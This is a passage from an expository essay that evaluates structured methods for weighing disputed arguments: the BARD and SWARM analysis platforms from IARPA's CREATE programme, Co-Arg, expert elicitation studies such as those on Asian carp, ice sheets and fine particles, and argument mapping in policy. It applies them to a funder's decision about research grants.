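Lengbeyer argued that the value of argument mapping would depend on how it compares with rival methods, and CREATE's comparison would have tested several methods on the same problems. The results might still have been hard to interpret, because if people who enjoy probability had chosen BARD and people who enjoy writing had chosen SWARM, the scores could have reflected the users more than the systems. Without that comparison, the evidence comes mostly from developers who tested their own systems against ordinary ways of working.

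### How a group builds a network in BARD

BARD stands for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi. It lets people with no experience of Bayesian networks build one together. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, illustrate it with Sam, an Olympic swimmer who has failed a drug test. About 1% of swimmers take performance-enhancing drugs. The test catches 95% of those who do and wrongly accuses 2% of those who don't. The group works through six steps:

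1. **Explore the problem.** The analysts list the hypotheses and the evidence. Sam may or may not have cheated. Two samples tested positive, and her doctor confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger the test.
2. **Choose the variables.** These include cheating, taking the medicine, and the result of each sample.
3. **Draw the arrows.** Cheating and the medicine can each cause a positive result, so both have arrows pointing to the results.
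4. **Fill in the probabilities.** For example, the medicine raises the chance of a false positive from 2% to 10%.
5. **Explore the network.** The first positive sample raises the probability that Sam cheated from 1% to 32%, and the second raises it to 96%. Entering the medicine lowers it to 49%, because the medicine partly explains the results away.
6. **Write the report.** The software supplies headings and drafts sentences from the network. The rules require 98% certainty for a ban, so the report should clear Sam.

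At each step, analysts work alone until they share a first attempt. They can then see and discuss one another's work under pseudonyms, copy parts of it, and return to earlier steps. A facilitator either combines their work or chooses the best individual version. Nicholson and colleagues found the repeated rounds of a traditional Delphi study far too slow for six steps. In their faster version, people see one another's answers directly, so some of the social pressure that Delphi is meant to remove may return.

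### The individual test

Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a version of BARD without the group features. They gave 59 people three invented problems, with up to two and a half hours for each problem. Twenty-nine people used the network software and 30 wrote their answers in a blank Word document. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for explanations, such as a remark that one source was more reliable than another.

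| | With network software | With Word | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | 48% | 32% | 0.85 |
| Marks for the probability questions | 48% | 20% | 1.62 |

The last column divides the difference by the spread of scores in the Word group. The software helped most with the probabilities, as expected of a tool that calculates them. Its users still lost more than half the marks, because the software miscalculates if someone leaves out a variable or an arrow.

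The software group had up to three and a half hours of training, while the Word group had one and a half, mostly general advice such as explaining one's reasoning and considering what information might be missing. So the experiment shows that the software and lessons in using it are better than general advice, but not that the software is better than an equally long course on Bayes' rule. Such a course might have helped a lot, since a short one greatly improved analysts' consistency in Mandel's earlier study.

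### The group test

Korb and colleagues then tested the full system on 256 people over five weeks. They randomly assigned 198 to use BARD in 25 teams of six to nine, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

| Problem | Main difficulty | BARD teams' marks | Individuals' marks | Difference in standard deviations |
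|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | An introductory problem | 57% | 27% | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | One cause explains another away | 54% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Pieces of evidence depend on each other | 27% | 14% | 1.4 |

These effects far exceed IARPA's first target and even its last one. They are two or three times the gain of about 0.7 that van Gelder found for university courses that used argument mapping. But students on those courses took general tests of critical thinking, whereas Korb and colleagues chose problems that were "ideally suited" to Bayesian networks. The Cyberattack problem is the most like the funder's two letters, because it depends on overlapping evidence. Even the teams earned only 27% of the marks on it. Many of the lost marks were for explanations that people seldom think to write down.

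About half the participants in each group left before the end. During the initial training, 29% of the BARD group left, compared with 12% of the others. If people left because they found networks difficult, the results of the remaining teams would make BARD look better than it should. Korb and colleagues answer that agencies would offer BARD only to analysts who wanted to use it, so a test on willing users is more relevant. That is reasonable for an agency choosing optional software, but such a test doesn't show how a typical analyst would do with BARD.

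The markers could recognise BARD reports from their layout. To check for bias, Korb and colleagues disguised 30 reports to look like the other group's and found no detectable effect on the marks.

### Group size and the other features

BARD's teams had about five active members, and everyone in the comparison group worked alone. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't separate the software's effect from the effect of group size. They followed IARPA's choice of comparison, since analysts typically work alone, and couldn't afford a third condition with groups using Google's software.

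Group size could have a large effect on scores. Suppose five people each wrote a report alone and submitted only the best one. If scores follow a bell curve, that report would be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average person's, even without discussion or a network. BARD's facilitators could do something similar by submitting one team member's report. They wouldn't always recognise the best one, so their gain from choosing would be smaller, but it could still account for a large part of the 1.4 to 2.2.

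Comparing the two tests, which both used the Kernel Error and Cyberattack problems, also suggests caution. People who used the software on their own earned 48% of the marks, and BARD teams earned 41%. The group test found a larger effect only because its comparison group earned just 17%, against 32% in the individual test. Korb and colleagues point out that the individual test took place in a laboratory, with large bonuses for good answers, whereas the group test was online without such bonuses. They think teamwork helped BARD's users make up for these disadvantages. That may be true, but nobody has tested the same people with and without a team.

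Some separate evidence suggests that exchanging ideas helps. In an experiment by Bolger and colleagues, people drew the structure of a network, saw structures that other members of their group had supposedly drawn, and revised their own. Their structures improved by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the researchers had selected the other structures beforehand, so participants may have seen better work than a real team would produce.

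BARD's report template could also have raised the marks. It reminds people to state details such as the competing hypotheses and how likely each was at the start. The markers gave points for specific observations, so a reminder to include them could improve a score even if the writer's reasoning stayed the same. Korb and colleagues did not measure how much the template or the automatic explanations contributed.

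### Problems that supplied the probabilities

The most important limit for the funder is that the problems gave participants the probabilities they needed. Korb and colleagues did this so that every problem would have an undisputed answer. They compare a network to a calculator, which gives the right result if people enter the right numbers. Their experiments are good evidence that people combine given probabilities better with BARD, but no evidence that BARD helps anyone judge how strong an informal argument is.

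The funder has to estimate the probabilities as well as combine them, and one bad guess can distort the result more than wrongly treating the two letters as independent. BARD would help the funder avoid the mistake about independence. It might not correct a bad guess, though a discussion with colleagues could lead someone to question it.

Korb and colleagues say that future tests must include problems in which participants estimate the probabilities themselves. Researchers could give teams written arguments about finished research projects without revealing the outcomes. The teams would choose their own input probabilities, and the researchers would compare their final probabilities with the outcomes of many projects. This would test the funder's whole task, including choosing the inputs, which software can't calculate.

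### SWARM and professional analysts

The Melbourne team's SWARM imposes much less structure. It uses a method called Contending Analyses, which Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform* describes. Between 5 and 50 people work on a problem online. Some write rival answers, others comment, add sources or edit, and the group votes for the best answer. People don't have to draw a diagram or state conditional probabilities, so SWARM needs very little training.

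Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, tested the SWARM platform with professional analysts. Groups using it wrote reports that were better reasoned, by 1.37 standard deviations, than those the same analysts wrote with their organisations' normal tools and methods. If the quality of reports follows a bell curve, the average SWARM report was better than about 91% of the ordinary ones.

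This study has an advantage over the BARD experiments because it tested professionals rather than members of the public. But if the analysts' normal method was to work alone, the study also compares groups with individuals. Groups can benefit from having more people by voting for the best of several drafts, and they might gain a lot by doing that in an ordinary shared document. SWARM's developers also ran the study.

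### Why better reasoning need not mean more accuracy

US agencies usually judge the quality of reasoning with the IC Rating Scale, which is based on official standards for analysis. Raters check, for example, whether a report considers alternatives and contrary information, uses all its sources, and expresses uncertainty. Wright (2020) used the scale in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* to rate reports that Australian teams wrote on SWARM.

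In a forum post, *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, members of the Melbourne group list several faults in the scale. Individual raters often disagree about the same report, though the average of several raters is more reliable. Some of the criteria are ambiguous, and it is unclear whether the scale measures how good the reasoning is. The government issued the underlying standards in 2015, and Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2019), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, describe their study as the first empirical investigation of them. The Melbourne group has proposed a simpler test in which raters look for particular flaws in the reasoning. It is quicker to apply, but it gives no credit for strengths other than avoiding those flaws.

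Even a perfect scale of this kind wouldn't measure accuracy. The forum post defines a well-reasoned analysis as one whose arguments establish its conclusion. Such an analysis can still be wrong if a trusted source lied or the crucial fact was missing, and careless analysts are sometimes right by luck. Good reasoning should lead to more accurate conclusions over many cases, but in the British experiment with ACH, the table improved analysts' judgement of the evidence without making them more accurate.

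The BARD tests are better here because the problems had correct answers and the markers rewarded people for finding them. Neither kind of test covers the funder's case, in which somebody has to choose the numbers and the result has to be right. A SWARM team could write the funder an excellent report on H, considering every objection and stating its confidence clearly, and still have little basis for choosing 30% over 40%.

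### Co-Arg and TRACE

George Mason University's Co-Arg resembles an argument map with verbal probabilities attached. In one of Boicu and colleagues' examples, analysts want to know whether a sect called Hakka is developing chemical weapons, which would require expertise, materials and money. When a conclusion needs several conditions, Co-Arg gives it the rating of the least likely condition. If all three conditions are "likely" (55–70%), Co-Arg rates the conclusion "likely" too.

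This rule is easy to use, but it can make a conclusion look much too probable. If the three conditions are independent and each has a probability of 65%, the chance that all three hold is 27%, not the 65% the rule gives. The weakest-condition rule is correct only if the other conditions always hold whenever the least likely one does. For the critic's letter, it would put the chance that P1 and P2 are both true at 50%, although the funder's numbers imply 30%.

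Co-Arg also warns users who have entered only evidence that favours a hypothesis. This check is useful, and the funder could make it by hand. Boicu and colleagues describe the system but don't report whether it improved anyone's conclusions.

The Syracuse team's TRACE tested existing techniques with people working alone. Korb and colleagues mention that the Syracuse team also had some success with flexible report templates, which supports the idea that BARD's results came partly from its template.

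### Use in agencies since then

Only SWARM reached CREATE's second phase. Hunt Lab attributes this to results from the first phase, when tests showed that SWARM improved the quality of analysis by more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions". IARPA had planned a third phase, but the programme ended in February 2020, more than a year early. As an example of the programme's value, IARPA cites a report on the pandemic that about 100 Australian researchers wrote using SWARM.

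Wright tried SWARM in a small pilot at an Australian government intelligence workplace, and then in a competition between teams from the public and from intelligence organisations. SWARM supported most aspects of teamwork but was weaker on efficiency, communication and tracking who was responsible for what. Wright concluded that technical and cultural problems prevented agencies from adopting it for everyday work without further research, and that it was more immediately useful for training. This unfavourable conclusion is more credible because one of Wright's supervisors, van Gelder, helped to develop SWARM.

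A separate project encountered similar problems. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes CISpaces, a program designed with analysts for building arguments from evidence to hypotheses and recording where each piece of information came from. Analysts who tried it gave answers suggesting they would use it in their daily work. The researchers measured whether analysts accepted the program, not whether it made them more accurate. CISpaces was still an early prototype, and its main drawback was that it didn't fit the formats the analysts' organisations use to receive information and issue reports.

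## How the methods have performed in policy analysis

Governments also have to act on disputed arguments, and some have used these methods for real decisions. A case is good evidence for a method if officials used the result, the result changed what they did, and someone later compared the result with what happened. Hardly any cases meet all three conditions, and the third is the one they meet least often.

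### A pandemic report in three weeks

The pandemic report that IARPA cites in SWARM's favour is *COVID-19 Roadmap to Recovery* (2020), from the Group of Eight, an association of Australian research universities. The association brought together more than a hundred researchers, from epidemiologists to philosophers, who wrote the report in under three weeks using remote meetings and "a special collaborative reasoning platform". The association then presented it to the federal government.

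Three weeks is fast for a group that size. Analysts in the first British funding pilot needed about six weeks to model a single topic. But the report is weak evidence for argument maps, because SWARM isn't mapping software. *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis* describes a workspace with one pane for the problem, one for drafts and sources, and one for chat, plus optional tools for considering alternative hypotheses and links between people or events.

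The report's influence on policy is hard to judge because it made no single recommendation. The Group of Eight explained two options, eliminating the virus or "controlled adaptation" to it, and left the choice to the nation, so the report can't be marked right or wrong on that choice. Almost any policy the government adopted would have resembled one of the options, so a match between report and policy is weak evidence of influence. A simple way to measure influence would have been to ask officials which option they favoured before and after they read the report, as in the eight steps for an expert panel.

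### A map of the climate-engineering debate

A better example of mapping comes from Germany, where the research ministry commissioned six studies of climate engineering in 2010. Climate engineering means large-scale attempts to offset the effects of greenhouse gases by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. The philosophers Gregor Betz and Sebastian Cacean used mapping software called Argunet for the part on ethics (Betz 2013, *Mapping the climate engineering controversy*).

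Some critics in that debate wanted to ban research on climate engineering altogether. *The Macrostructure of the Overall Debate*, a chapter of the published study, explains that several ethical arguments support such a ban independently of the objections to other claims in the debate, so answering those objections doesn't answer the case against research. The map also includes the claim that cutting emissions is preferable to deploying climate engineering. This claim mainly helps the critics, but most proponents accept it too. It therefore isn't a crux for either side, and a critic would waste time defending it to those proponents.

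The ministry's six studies went into one interdisciplinary assessment, so the map contributed to a document that officials had ordered. Argunet's *Mapping the Climate Engineering Controversy* (2013) concludes that mapping is "very helpful in compiling assessment reports". This is the mappers' own judgment about writing a report, and it doesn't show whether the map changed the ministry's decisions.

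It would be fair to judge the map by whether important arguments turned out to be missing, but not by later events, since it makes no forecast. The study describes the debate as of spring 2011, so a reader today would need to add more than a decade of arguments.

Argument mapping is still at the demonstration stage. *Argumentkartierung von politischen Debatten* ("Argument mapping of political debates", 2024) maps the German dispute over whether a decentralised energy system is desirable, to show how maps can reveal trade-offs. It describes combining different kinds of knowledge in public consultations as a methodological problem that is still unsolved.

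### Asian carp in Lake Erie

Expert elicitation has a much longer record of use. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list 49 studies since 2006 that used Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their scores on test questions. The subjects include nitrogen in Chesapeake Bay, volcanic eruptions in Iceland and errors by air traffic controllers. One of the best-documented studies is about bighead and silver carp, two Asian fish that Americans imported in the early 1970s to control algae in ponds. The fish escaped and spread through the rivers, and officials feared they would reach the Great Lakes.

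Wittmann, Cooke and colleagues interviewed 11 experts in 2012 for *Use of structured expert judgment to forecast invasions*. They asked how many carp Lake Erie would support if the fish became established, and how the carp would affect four valuable native species. The experts expected the carp's total weight to be similar to that of several commercial and sport fish species combined. But they were fairly sure that the effect on the four native species would be small.

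That answer is surprising because the US government had already spent over $150 million on keeping the carp out. But the study left out tributaries, recreation and water quality, so it didn't show that the money was wasted.

Wittmann and colleagues tested the experts with 20 questions about the lake, such as the total weight of yellow perch in 2011, and received answers to 15 of them in time. Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, report the scores:

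| | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Expert 9 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| The five best-calibrated experts, weighted by score | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| All 11 experts, equal weights | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

This was an unusually good panel, in which nine of the 11 experts passed the usual threshold for statistical accuracy. But the standard procedure gave Expert 4 all the weight, so the combined answer is his alone. Expert 9 had a higher product of calibration and information scores, but the cut-off depends only on calibration, so the procedure could not include him without including everyone at least as well calibrated. Several other experts had calibration scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and with 15 questions, differences that small could easily be luck.

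The study is well known for its out-of-sample validation. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using between one and six of the test questions, checked them against the other questions, and repeated this for nearly 10,000 different selections. Performance weights still beat equal weights on average, though by less than before. The term "out-of-sample validation" could mislead, because all of the questions were about things like perch numbers and what bass had eaten, and none tested the forecasts about carp.

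Those forecasts describe what would happen if the carp became established, so if officials keep the fish out, nobody will find out whether Expert 4 was right.

The same experts also estimated how well 17 methods would keep the carp out. Wittmann, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Using Structured Expert Judgment to Assess Invasive Species Prevention*, explain that field experiments on this scale are expensive or impossible. The most drastic method was physically separating the Great Lakes from the Mississippi, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to $10 billion. Expert 4 and the equal-weighted panel gave nearly the same middle estimates for separation and for electric barriers, the two most promising methods. They disagreed about some cheaper methods. Expert 4 considered chemical attractants and repellents promising but the panel did not, and the panel rated nets higher than Expert 4 did.

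The weighting hardly affected the middle estimates for the most expensive option, but it had more effect on the width of the ranges. Cooke and colleagues consider the equal-weighted ranges too wide to be useful in practice, except for separation. They don't name any decision that the results changed.

### A seaway with a forty-nine-year payback

The older nine-expert study of invasive species in the Great Lakes shows how an elicitation can produce a policy conclusion that looks firmer than it is. Ships from the Atlantic reach the lakes through the St Lawrence Seaway and have carried invasive species with them. Colson and Cooke describe how the experts estimated what the lakes would be like if the Seaway had never opened. The researchers turned the differences into money:

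| Yearly loss from species brought by ships | Middle estimate |
|---|---|
| Sport fishing | $106 million |
| Water intake for industry and households | $27 million |
| Commercial fishing | $5.3 million |
| Total | $138.3 million |

They then projected that preventing further invasions would save more than $1.45 billion over 50 years, slightly more than the $1.41 billion that the Seaway would save in transport costs. On those figures, closing the Seaway to ocean-going ships would pay off after 49 years.

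The two totals differ by about 3%. For sport fishing alone, the experts saw a one in twenty chance that the loss exceeded $800 million a year, nearly eight times the middle estimate. The researchers also left out wildlife viewing because the experts' ranges for it were very wide. The costs and savings are of similar size, and nobody knows which is larger. The study is still useful because it shows that cheaper measures, such as making ships exchange their ballast water at sea, pay for themselves sooner, and that conclusion doesn't depend on such a narrow margin.

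### How much the ice sheets will add

In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an expert elicitation on how much the melting ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea levels. The experts' ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with their scores on the test questions.

Other climate scientists reanalysed the answers and proposed a different way of combining them. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that it amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles. If one expert expects a rise of 10 to 20 centimetres and another expects 80 to 90, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45 to 55 centimetres, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives an even chance of each expert's range, so a coastal planner would know to prepare for both. Colson and Cooke tried percentile averaging on 33 panels, and the combined answer failed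 the usual test of statistical accuracy in 18 of them.

A larger elicitation, with 22 experts, followed in 2019. Their combined median estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. They put the chance of more than 178 centimetres at one in twenty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on this study in 2021 for its high-end projections, to which it assigned low confidence.

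It is much harder to say whether any town built a higher sea wall because of it, and the forecasts themselves can't be fully tested until 2100. Sea wall planners care most about the extreme figure, which is also the hardest to check, because one-in-twenty events happen only occasionally even when the forecasts are perfect.

Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke (2016), in *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change*, point out that climate models themselves depend on expert judgement, so a forecast based only on models would still involve it. They want formal methods for combining model results with expert judgement, so that other researchers can see and reproduce what the experts contributed.

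### Fine particles and the law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used expert elicitation to estimate how many deaths a given cut in fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and dust in polluted air, would prevent. EPA (2004) explained to outside reviewers that conclusive data were often missing and that the National Research Council had recommended formally asking experts. It also asked the reviewers how to combine the answers, since the experts' curves relating pollution to deaths had different shapes. If one expert believes there is a safe level of pollution and another doesn't, simply averaging their curves doesn't resolve the disagreement.

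The full study questioned 12 experts. On the whole, they expected cleaner air to save more lives than the agency's usual method implied, but they were less certain of the number. The agency included the results in its 2006 analysis of the costs and benefits of tighter limits on fine particles.

The agency could not lawfully have based those limits on the elicitation, because the Clean Air Act requires it to set them on health grounds, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that it may not consider costs. It used the experts' figures only after setting the limits, in a document explaining to Congress and the public what the limits were worth. For rules where the agency may weigh costs, such as some limits on engines, the same figures could affect what it decides.

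The EPA took expert elicitation seriously enough to set up a task force on it. But the *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2009) was a draft and carried a notice that it did not represent the agency's position.

### Morgan's warnings

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had run elicitations on climate and energy for about two decades when he published *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He supports the method when a decision can't wait for more research, but considers it an abuse to use elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the research. The funder might be tempted to do this by asking a panel whether H is true instead of paying somebody to try the methods on a frontier model.

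In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk partly based on the paper, Morgan lists several ways an elicitation can fail. Colson and Cooke take their warning about predicting people's behaviour from him. He adds that words such as "likely" are no substitute for numbers. Members of a senior EPA science committee differed by a factor of about ten thousand in the lowest probability they would call "likely".

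Experts are also overconfident, even about physical measurements. For more than two decades, the published range for the speed of light excluded the value that physicists now accept.

Morgan's remedy is to challenge the expert's estimates during the interview. In his example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best guess last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. He also brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can mention studies the expert seems to have overlooked. The funder could use all of these techniques in an afternoon.

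His most controversial advice is usually not to combine the answers at all. If experts have different theories of how something works, the average may represent nobody's view. Combining is most dangerous when the numbers will go into a further calculation, as they do in the premise route. Suppose two experts assess the critic's first letter like this:

| | P1 | P2 if P1 is true | Chance that both are true | H |
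|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert D | 90% | 30% | 27% | 35.6% |
| Expert E | 30% | 90% | 27% | 35.6% |
| Premises averaged first | 60% | 60% | 36% | 32.4% |

The two experts agree about H, but averaging their premises produces a lower figure that neither accepts. If the funder combines their answers, it should first do the whole calculation separately with each expert's numbers.

### The reply from Cooke's side

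Researchers disagreed about how to combine experts' judgments. Bolger and Rowe (2015) published a critical evaluation of the classical model in *Risk Analysis*. They doubted that test questions were a good basis for weighting experts, but thought that policy makers needed a single answer. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of their doubts about test questions but rejected the single answer. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that Bolger and Rowe had ignored a large body of public data on how experts and combinations of their judgments perform.

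Cooke is right that the data deserve an answer, since performance weights usually perform better on the test questions, as Colson and Cooke found by cross-validation. But those results compare ways of combining experts' answers, and don't show that policy makers decide better with one combined answer than with all the separate answers. The two sides are closer on this point than their exchange suggests. Colson and Cooke accept, citing Morgan, that a single distribution may not be best in every application, and they say that expert judgement should guide further research rather than be treated as final.

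The average of the funder's panel was 33.3%, above the tie point of 31.25%, so it favoured keeping the grants. Of the separate answers (25%, 34.8% and 40%), only Expert A's 25% favoured ending them, so the funder should next find out what A knows that B and C don't. A funder can look at both the average and the separate answers without extra work.

Most practical advice on running an expert panel has little evidence behind it. In 2021 *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options for health agencies, ran its own experiments, and found a lack of empirical support for almost every choice of method. It still recommends a standard procedure, based partly on general principles. For example, it prefers experts who know the subject to experts trained in probability, and it favors questions about things an expert might observe directly.

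For a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease, 74 experts sat on 134 overlapping panels and answered remotely. Colson and Cooke report that these experts did worse than those interviewed in person, and suggest that the distance may be the reason. This is some evidence that a funder who plans to email a questionnaire should at least call each expert too.

### A network that forecast the fate of polar bears

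Bayesian networks are common in environmental research, but comparisons between their policy forecasts and later outcomes are hard to find. Steven Amstrup, Bruce Marcot and David Douglas built a prominent network in 2007, while the US government was deciding whether to protect polar bears under the Endangered Species Act. It combined projections of sea ice with other pressures on the bears, such as hunting and oil development. The most probable outcome was that bears would disappear by mid-century from regions that held about two-thirds of them in 2007.

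The government listed the polar bear as a threatened species in May 2008, and the forecast was part of the evidence. But the government had proposed the listing in January 2007, months before the network existed, so the network can't have prompted the proposal. It may have made the final decision easier to defend, or kept the government from withdrawing the proposal.

The polar bear network's probabilities came largely from one specialist on the species, and the modellers described it as a first version that needed input from others. The funder's network for the two letters has the same weakness. Researchers can compare the ice projections with satellite records every year, but that tests only one input. Even if those projections are accurate, the network's predictions of how bears respond to losing ice could be wrong. Similarly, a laboratory could confirm P1 without showing whether the methods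 carry over.

### When opponents check the facts together

In regulatory disputes, the method closest to looking for a double crux is *joint fact-finding*, in which opposing parties agree on who should investigate a disputed question and how. The dispute over fine particles is a good example. The EPA set its first limits on them in 1997, relying partly on a Harvard study of six American cities, which found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality.

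Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The EPA and vehicle makers fund the institute jointly, so neither side could easily dismiss it as working for the other. Its team got access to the confidential records, checked them against the original documents, and reported in 2000 that the figure was 28%. The main result held when the team analysed the data in many other ways. A new finding was that the association with pollution was stronger among people with less education.

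This is a rare case in which somebody checked the result. The check didn't change the decision, because the limits were already in place and the reanalysis supported them. But a failure to reproduce the 26% could have changed a great deal, so the reanalysis was worth doing for the same reason it is worth paying to check P1.

It also didn't end the dispute. Two decades later the agency was still arguing about studies with confidential data. In January 2021 it issued a rule to give them less weight, and a court threw the rule out within weeks. For at least some of the critics, the accuracy of the Harvard figures was evidently not the crux. This might have become clear sooner if both sides had written down beforehand what they would conclude from each result, as scientists in adversarial collaborations do.

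### Why the successes are easier to find

The published record probably makes all these methods look better than they are, because people have more reason to report successes than failures. An office that ignored its consultants' diagram has no reason to publish that fact, and the consultants have a reason to keep it quiet. As an invented example, suppose 50 government offices try one of the methods and it improves the decision in 10. If people write up eight of those 10 cases and four of the other 40, a reader will find 12 reports, two-thirds of them favourable, about a method that helped one time in five.

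Many of the favourable verdicts come from people with a stake in the method. The mappers judged their own climate-engineering map, and Hunt Lab promotes the platform it developed. In the magazine Resources, Cooke lists signs that expert judgement is becoming respectable. They include a journal choosing the ice-sheet paper as one of its ten highlights, and the US National Academies supporting use of the method to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. A method can gain this kind of acceptance without being accurate. Cooke also mentions that an Australian method based on his own, with added features of Delphi, reportedly did well in a forecasting tournament, but he says nobody has released the data.

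Cooke's school has done more than most to limit the problem. Colson and Cooke analysed every professionally commissioned study they knew of from about eight years, including those in which performance weights did worse. The data from the older studies are public. Nobody has compiled a similar register for argument maps or joint fact-finding, so nobody can count their failures.

Even a complete register can't include outcomes that nobody observed. Researchers later learned the true answers to the questions that mattered in only two of the 45 studies from before 2007, and in none of the next 33. The exceptions tend to be short-term forecasts, such as financial ones, where the answer becomes known while people are still interested in it.

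The funder can avoid some of this bias in its own records. H has a three-year deadline, so the funder will learn the answer. For each letter, it should record its probability before and after, the method it used and the grant decision it would have made without that method. It should include the letters that changed nothing, because a file of only memorable cases would have the same bias as the published record.
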